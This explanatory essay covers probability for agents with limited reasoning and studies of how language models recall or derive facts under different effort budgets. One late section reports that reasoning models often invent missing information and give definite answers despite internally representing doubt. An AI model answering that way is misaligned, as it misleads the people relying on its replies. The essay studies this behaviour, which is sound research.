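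Under Hacking's approach, what counts as coherent depends on how much the agent has noticed. The reader knows that a number can't be both prime and not prime, so giving 60% to each is still a mistake. But for an agent that hasn't noticed this, all four combinations of true and false are possible. Every point in the square is then coherent, including (0.6, 0.6), so the dominance argument doesn't rule it out, and in general the theory can criticise an agent less when the agent understands less.

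I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic rule, had recognised the problem by 1950 and suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Good later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for those that change through thinking alone. The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a reply to Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that for a height of zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this check. Corfield supposes a 10% chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway, so the credence rises to

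0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83%.

The person already knew the area of a ring. They have learned only that their own formula agrees with it.

Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources also restricts the demand for coherence, applying it only to a limited set of statements and the deductions the agent can carry out among them. If the reader's set contains "8,051 is prime" and its negation but not "8,051 = 83 × 97", the reader can coherently give each of the two a credence of 50%. As with Hacking's proposal, somebody has to decide what the agent can deduce, which is often what an examiner is trying to find out.

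Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, discuss another strategy, which they trace to Good's idea of a "statistician's stooge", an assistant who hides part of the evidence. Suppose the assistant randomly picks a number close to 8,051 that isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and doesn't reveal it. A credence of about 50% that the hidden number is prime is then coherent. But the reader can see that the number in question is 8,051, and the standard theory requires people to use all their evidence.

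Seidenfeld and colleagues propose instead to accept that limited agents are incoherent and to measure how incoherent they are. A simple measure is the amount a bookmaker could be certain to win from the agent. An agent with 60% credence in a claim and 60% in its negation would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together always return $1, losing 20 cents, while an agent with 51% in each would lose only 2 cents. This measure works well when the agent can find its own inconsistencies. It works less well for a $1 ticket that pays if 8,051 is prime, where the certain loss equals the credence itself. As the reader rules out more possible prime factors, that loss rises from 11 cents to 97, so by this measure sound reasoning makes the reader more incoherent until they find a factor.

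### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set a weaker standard and describe an algorithm that meets it. They imagine a market in mathematical statements.

1. A slow process proves theorems, day after day.
2. Each day the agent assigns probabilities to statements, including many that the process hasn't reached. A probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.
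3. Traders buy and sell tickets at these prices. Each trader follows a strategy that a reasonably fast program can compute (formally, one that runs in polynomial time).
4. The agent meets the standard, which they call the logical induction criterion, if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The usual betting argument forbids even one certain loss, so a single losing ticket on 8,051 is enough for the reader to fail. The new criterion allows the reader to lose 50 cents to someone who knows the factors. An agent fails only if a trader can exploit the same weakness on one statement after another without the prices adjusting.

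In another reply to Yuan, Oscar Cunningham explains that the algorithm combines all the possible traders into one giant trader and looks for prices at which that trader would not buy or sell. Such prices always exist if every trader's bets change smoothly with the price. Nobody can then exploit the agent, because the giant trader would have traded on the same opportunity.

If nobody can find a quick way to predict the late digits of π, an agent that meets this criterion learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that any particular one is a 7. If it kept giving 20%, traders could profit by repeatedly selling tickets on these claims. The agent also learns to recognise patterns among statements before the slow process proves them, and its probabilities become coherent as time goes to infinity.

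These guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities, and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. An examiner also can't use the criterion as a test, since an agent could report absurd probabilities for the first thousand days and still meet it. A finite set of answers can show that an agent is incoherent, but not that it fails the criterion.

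### What a score pays for working out the answer

A scoring rule also gives an agent a reason to think before answering. Suppose the agent's credence is p and it could settle the question by reasoning. It would then end up certain that the statement is true with probability p, and certain that it is false with probability 1 − p. In the earlier drawing with the convex curve G, the expected gain is

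pG(1) + (1 − p)G(0) − G(p),

which is the height at p of the straight line between the ends of the curve, minus the height of the curve itself. For the Brier rule this equals p(1 − p). For the logarithmic rule it is the entropy of the agent's credences, measured with natural logarithms. The last column of the table is for a three-way answer with an error penalty of 3.

| Credence in the likelier answer | Brier | Logarithmic | Three-way, L = 3 |
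| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An agent that is equally unsure about a coin toss and a fact it could work out would gain as much from becoming certain of either, but it can't work out the coin toss by thinking. Good proved in 1967 that information never lowers the expected value of a decision if getting it takes no effort. So if thinking took no effort, a rational agent would have no reason to stop while it might still learn something useful. Because thinking does take effort, the agent stops when it expects the effort of going on to outweigh the gain.

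Suppose the reader who has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 needs ten seconds for each further division and values a minute at half a point, so the time for one division is worth 1/12 of a point. With L = 3, the reader would abstain for 0 points, and finding a factor would turn that into a right answer worth 1. The chance that 11 divides the number is 1/11, slightly more than 1/12, so trying it is worthwhile. It turns out not to be a factor, and the chance for 13 is 1/13, slightly less than 1/12. Continuing until the answer is certain would take about 13 more divisions on average, and that time is worth more than the 1 point it would earn. The reader therefore stops after 11 and says "I don't know".

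That reply means "not worth working out". A knowledge procedure would return "?" here, but the reader stops as much because of how highly they value a minute as because of what they know. A reader who values a minute at a tenth of a point would carry on and find the factors. A reader who values it at half a point would also find them if they started by looking for a difference of two squares, which takes only a few seconds.

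Two scoring rules with the same confidence threshold can give an agent different incentives to work out an answer. An error penalty of 3 and a reward of 0.75 for abstaining both give a threshold of 75%. But an agent that would otherwise abstain gains 1 point by working out the answer under the penalty, and only 0.25 under the reward. If the agent counts the effort as a loss of half a point, it does the work under the penalty but not under the reward. A higher penalty also makes it more worthwhile to check an answer that already seems likely. An agent that is 90% sure gains 0.2 points from becoming certain when the penalty is 1, and 1 point when the penalty is 9. An examiner who raises the penalty may therefore get more careful reasoning as well as more abstentions, and can't assume that the agent's credences stay the same.

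Reasoning that doesn't settle the question can also be valuable. In Corfield's example, checking the formula against the flat ring has a 60% chance of raising the credence from 50% to 83% and a 40% chance of showing that the formula is wrong, so the check lowers the expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.08. With a three-way answer, such reasoning is valuable only if it might change the reply. With L = 3, an argument that can only move a credence from 50% to 40% or 60% doesn't improve the expected score, because the agent abstains in either case. Under the Brier rule, the same argument lowers the expected penalty by 0.01.

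### Rules that reward effort

If the scoring rule affects how hard an agent works, an examiner can look for the rule that elicits the most work. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert can flip the coin any number of times today, at a cost of c per flip, and then reports the probability that it will land heads when someone flips it tomorrow. After 6 heads in 8 flips, for example, an honest expert reports 7/10.

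The Brier rule shows how effort depends on cost. If the coin's real probability of heads is x, then n flips leave an expected squared error of about x(1 − x)/n, and the expert loses that many points. The flips themselves cost cn. The total is lowest when

n = √(x(1 − x)/c).

For a fair coin and a penalty of 0.0001 points per flip, this gives 50 flips and a typical error of 7 percentage points. To halve the error, the expert needs 200 flips, and will make that many only if the penalty per flip is 16 times smaller or all the scores are multiplied by 16.

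Under other rules, the expert flips more often where the curve G bends more sharply. For small c, the average error is then proportional to

∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^¼ dx.

Neyman and colleagues prove that an index of this kind correctly ranks any two rules that meet some technical conditions, once c is small enough. To make the comparison fair, they scale the rules so that an expert scores 0 on average with no flips and 1 with perfect information. They also find the unique best rule. The formula above gives an average error about 3% higher than the minimum for the logarithmic rule, 10% for the Brier rule and 17% for the spherical rule, so the choice among the standard rules matters less than the size of the reward.

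The examiner can rank the rules knowing only that c is small and the same for every flip, but needs the value of c to predict how many flips the expert will make. The model also assumes that evidence accumulates gradually, as it does in a poll. This assumption fails when a reader tests whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn. After 22 divisions the reader is nearly certain, wrongly, that it is prime, and the 23rd finds the factor 83.

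An examiner who wants a particular level of precision has to know more about the agent's costs. In *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues consider a buyer who wants an estimate of some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, with a precision of at least θ₀. Precision here is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. If S is the score from a strictly proper rule, the buyer can pay αS + β, with α positive, and the agent still does best by reporting honestly. The buyer chooses α so that, at θ₀, a small increase in precision raises the agent's expected payment by exactly as much as it raises the agent's cost, and β so that the expected payment covers the agent's total cost.

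For the logarithmic rule, α is 2θ₀ times the cost of an extra unit of precision. If each unit costs the agent $3 but the buyer believes it costs $1.50, α is half as large as it should be. The agent then does best to stop at half the required precision, though it still reports its estimate honestly.

Earlier schemes required the buyer to know the agent's costs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues avoid this with an auction. Several agents state their costs, the buyer picks the cheapest, and the second-lowest stated cost determines the payment. If the two lowest costs are $2 and $3 per unit, the winner has reason to deliver one and a half times the required precision. Misstating its cost doesn't help an agent, because the figure it gives affects only whether it wins. The proof assumes at least two agents, all indifferent to risk. It also assumes that each agent's cost of extra precision never falls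 as precision rises, and that the agents rank in the same order of cost at every level of precision.

Even without a second bidder, an examiner can learn something about how much effort a question takes a student by multiplying all the points by ten, so that a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 30. The confidence needed to justify answering is still 75%, but a reader who stopped testing divisors of 8,051 at 11 now has good reason to continue as far as 83, which divides it. Raising the stakes doesn't make it worthwhile to think longer about a stranger's birthday, because it can't be worked out by thinking.

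## Experiments that separate recall from derivation

Instead of raising the stakes, an examiner can change how long the agent may think. Suppose an examiner asks a reader for the prime factors of 21, of 8,051, of 26,797 and of a stranger's house number, and adds that none of the four numbers is prime. The error penalty is 1. The reader tries the primes in order and needs ten seconds for each division. The examiner proceeds in three steps:

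1. ask for the conclusion, here the factors, with an effort budget of five seconds;
2. ask again with a budget of five minutes;
3. ask for the premises, here the number itself and the method of division.

| Number | Premises | Five seconds | Five minutes | Status of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | known | right | right | known at once |
| 8,051 | known | withheld | right | derived within the budget |
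| 26,797 | known | withheld | withheld | derivable but not derived |
| The stranger's house number | one missing | withheld | withheld | underivable |

The reader finds that 83 divides 8,051 in just under four minutes. The factors of 26,797 are 127 and 211, and the reader would not reach 127 until ten seconds after the time runs out. With a six-minute budget, 26,797 would move up a row, so the status of an answer depends on the budget as well as the agent.

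The last three rows give the same result on a five-second test. On a five-minute test, the first row matches the second, and the third matches the fourth. The last two rows match on both tests, so the examiner has to ask about the premises to separate them.

An agent may also know a conclusion only because a teacher stated it, without knowing the premises. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the agent derived the conclusion, even if the agent took a while to answer.

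Questions about the premises can give away the conclusion, so the examiner should ask for the conclusion first and test division with an example such as 7,663 ÷ 79 instead of 8,051 ÷ 83. A person who sees the same question twice may keep thinking about it in between, so it is safer to test each budget on a separate group.

The examiner learns less about each answer when separate groups are tested on the premises and the conclusions. Suppose one group knows all the premises for 85% of the questions, and a similar group gets 65% of the conclusions right in five minutes. If everyone who got a conclusion right also knew its premises, then in 20% of all answers people knew the premises but failed to derive the conclusion. If the right answers included all the cases with a missing premise, the figure is 35%. With a language model, the examiner can avoid this problem by asking each question in a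 new conversation, as long as the model keeps no memory between them.

### Paying people to think, or giving them a day

Prior and Lupia (2008), in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, surveyed 1,220 Americans online shortly before the 2004 presidential election. Everyone got the same 14 questions about politics and the economy. Half of the participants had one minute for each question, and the other half had 24 hours for the whole set. Within each group, a randomly chosen half earned $1 for every right answer. The table shows the average number of right answers.

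| | One minute per question | 24 hours for all questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No payment | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| $1 per right answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The survey offered no "don't know" option and encouraged everyone to guess, so differences in readiness to guess probably don't explain these results.

With one minute per question, payment raised the average number of right answers by 11%. People can't learn much politics in a minute, so the paid group probably already knew most of the extra answers and searched their memories harder than the unpaid group, although a quick respondent might have looked up an answer on another screen. The gain came mainly from people who said they followed politics "some of the time", who averaged 3.9 right answers without payment and 5.2 with it. The most interested people gained little from payment, and the least interested gained nothing.

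The effect of extra time is harder to interpret because a right answer after 24 hours could come from memory, reasoning or a reference book. Prior and Lupia deliberately let people look things up because they wanted to measure how well people can find political information when they have the chance. Among people who weren't paid, those aged 60 and over averaged 4.6 right answers with one minute per question and 6.3 with 24 hours, while those under 35 did no better with the extra time.

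People could have derived the answers to some of the survey questions. One was how many of the 100 senators were Republicans, and any number from 51 to 59 counted as right. Someone who knew that the party had a majority, but not the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, could have derived an answer in that range. Measuring such derivations would have required a group with plenty of time but no access to references, and separate questions about the two premises.

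### Facts that a model can state in only one direction

An examiner can turn off a language model's web search to prevent it from looking up answers. The examiner can also limit how much computation the model does before answering by forbidding written reasoning, because a typical model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes.

The simplest derivation to test has one premise. For example, if Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, then one band that played its first gig there is Oasis. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. They called this the reversal curse, and researchers often took it to mean that models store such facts in only one direction.

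Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed the model the article's text up to that fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They also asked direct and reverse questions without this text. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and the reverse questions for 74%. Written reasoning reduced the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

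In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always recall it. The multiple-choice results only partly support this. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the question, using only the direct link. The improvement with written reasoning is better evidence, because the model had to produce the name itself. But it may have done so by naming several bands and checking each one.

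### Two known facts and no conclusion

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tests whether a model that knows that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, can say where Russ's spouse was born. The experiment trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 made-up pairs of facts like these. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

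The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they usually answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the table's terms, they derived the answer only within the larger budget.

The models did answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the same prompt. So if an examiner asks for both premises and then the conclusion in a single conversation, the earlier questions may make the model's success possible, as Socrates's questions did for the slave boy.

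Balesni and colleagues invented their facts so that the models could not have already memorised the conclusions. A model that can identify who is married to the performer of "Imagine" may have combined two facts about John Lennon, but it may also have been trained on many texts that mention the song and Yoko Ono together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use real facts but leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training text.

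Another way to rule out memorised conclusions is to remove the facts from a model's training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the names in the training text with placeholders. The resulting models could recall almost no facts, but they were better than otherwise identical models at answering questions from a passage. For example, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), got 28.0% right on one set of such questions, compared with 23.8% for its ordinary counterpart. If such a model reaches a correct conclusion, it has probably used the premises in the passage.

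Invented facts can also make models seem less capable than they are. When Balesni and colleagues taught a model that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, it could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The model had learned Python's creator in its original training, so only the fact about Kevin was new.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small model that they trained from scratch on invented facts. A language model processes a question in a series of layers. In this model, the earlier layers worked out the first step (the equivalent of "Russ's spouse is Hay"), which left the second step to the later layers. The later layers learned to do the second step only for facts that had served as a second step during training. For facts that had appeared only on their own, the later layers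 had learned only to pass on an answer that the earlier layers had already found. The failure largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues made the model run its question through the same layers twice.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found a similar problem in three existing models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, a model that learns in further training that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can state her new citizenship, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may name her old country's. The table shows how often the models answered such combined questions correctly without written reasoning.

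| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Further training, usual method | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Further training, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The usual method trains the model to output "Japan", but the second step needs the internal pattern the model forms when it processes "Japan". Shi's method trains the model to produce that pattern when it processes "the country she is a citizen of". Inserting the pattern by hand also helped models trained the usual way, so they could do the second step but lacked the first fact in a usable form. In fragmentation theory's terms, the models could access the new fact for one question but not for the other.

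Most of these models are small or date from 2024. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps shrinks in larger models, so the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

A model may also have information about an answer that it never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and measure knowledge as the share of all right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

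The score can be the probability that the model gives that answer, or the P(True) measure described earlier. It can also come from a probe, a simple program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The researchers train the probe on other questions, so it can't memorize the answers to these.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to answer "BMW", and its answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. P(True) did so in five and the probe in all eight.

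Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of the questions, a model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones.

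Repeated sampling also produces right answers that a model doesn't normally give. The models' standard answers were right for 21% of the questions, but at least one of 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44%. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because someone who can name 1,000 record labels will sometimes name the right one by luck. The probe's results are harder to explain by luck, but they show only that the model's internal activity distinguishes the right answer once someone supplies it. A fact that a model can't produce in 1,000 attempts isn't known in the sense used here. It also differs from a derivable fact, such as the factors of 8,051, because the model may need better access to what it has stored rather than another step of reasoning.

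### What written reasoning adds

Many models can answer with or without written reasoning, so an examiner can vary the effort budget without changing what the model has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Most of the questions ask for a single fact, with nothing to derive, but reasoning still improved the results of all three models on both sets. In one set, a minority of questions are labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, and reasoning did not clearly help more on these than on the others.

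A model that succeeds only with a larger budget may therefore have recalled the answer rather than derived it. To find out how reasoning helps recall, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
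| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler gave the model extra computation but no content, and that computation accounted for most of the gain on a single attempt. Writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, but beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results on SimpleQA Verified worse. Over many attempts, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning.

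The content of the reasoning also helps. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts produced most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one when given its own list of the earlier kings. The list may have helped the model recall the name, but listing the kings in order and counting to ten is also a way to derive the answer, so the line between recall and derivation isn't always clear.

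Facts that a model recalls wrongly can lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Comparing attempts at the same question still showed a gap, though apparently a smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting facts much as the table of prime factors does. For each fact, they recorded whether a model had stored it and whether the model could recall it without reasoning, only with reasoning, or not at all. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 30% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and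 at most about 20% of those they had not stored.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success at each task and question, it would count as storing 99% of the facts but recalling only 66%, even though the questions were no harder than the storage tasks. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. This exaggeration also doesn't explain why reasoning helps so much more with stored facts than with others.

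Models may not yet reason about facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B improved by just over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions, while the same instruction did not help the models with mathematics. The gain is small, but it means that a model that gets a fact wrong even with reasoning turned on may still be able to produce it.

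An examiner can partly separate derivation from better recall by comparing a model's answers after three kinds of text of equal length: filler, related facts that don't imply the answer, and premises that do. If the premises help no more than the related facts, the model is probably using them as cues to its memory. If only the premises help, the model is more likely to be inferring the answer.

### Questions with a missing premise

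More effort should not change the reply to a question with a missing premise. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose for a dog without knowing the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false assumption or ask about something that nobody knows. Others are mathematics or science problems from which the researchers removed necessary information.

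Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of training models to reason by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and they declined less often even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had focused on. One of them, s1.1, solved more of the solvable problems than its ordinary counterpart but often made up the missing information in unsolvable ones.

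The researchers also varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, the model answered solvable problems more accurately but did not decline unsolvable ones more often, and on one set of problems it declined less often. The second reasoning model showed the same pattern, while the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the comparison with ordinary models covers only two pairs, so the 24% may not apply to current models. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

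The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that doubt doesn't reliably lead to abstention. Instructions can help, since a prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models in AbstentionBench decline more often.

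Extra reasoning can also help a model abstain if it brings up facts that conflict with the obvious answer. When asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, several models name Quasimodo, a character in a novel. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model consider a question from several angles, such as history and fiction, and abstain if the answers conflict or if most of them amount to "I don't know". They report that this improves abstention on four sets of questions.

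An examiner who tests a model with growing effort budgets should include some questions with a missing premise. If the model starts to answer those as its budget grows, some of the other answers it gives only after long reasoning may also rest on invented premises.
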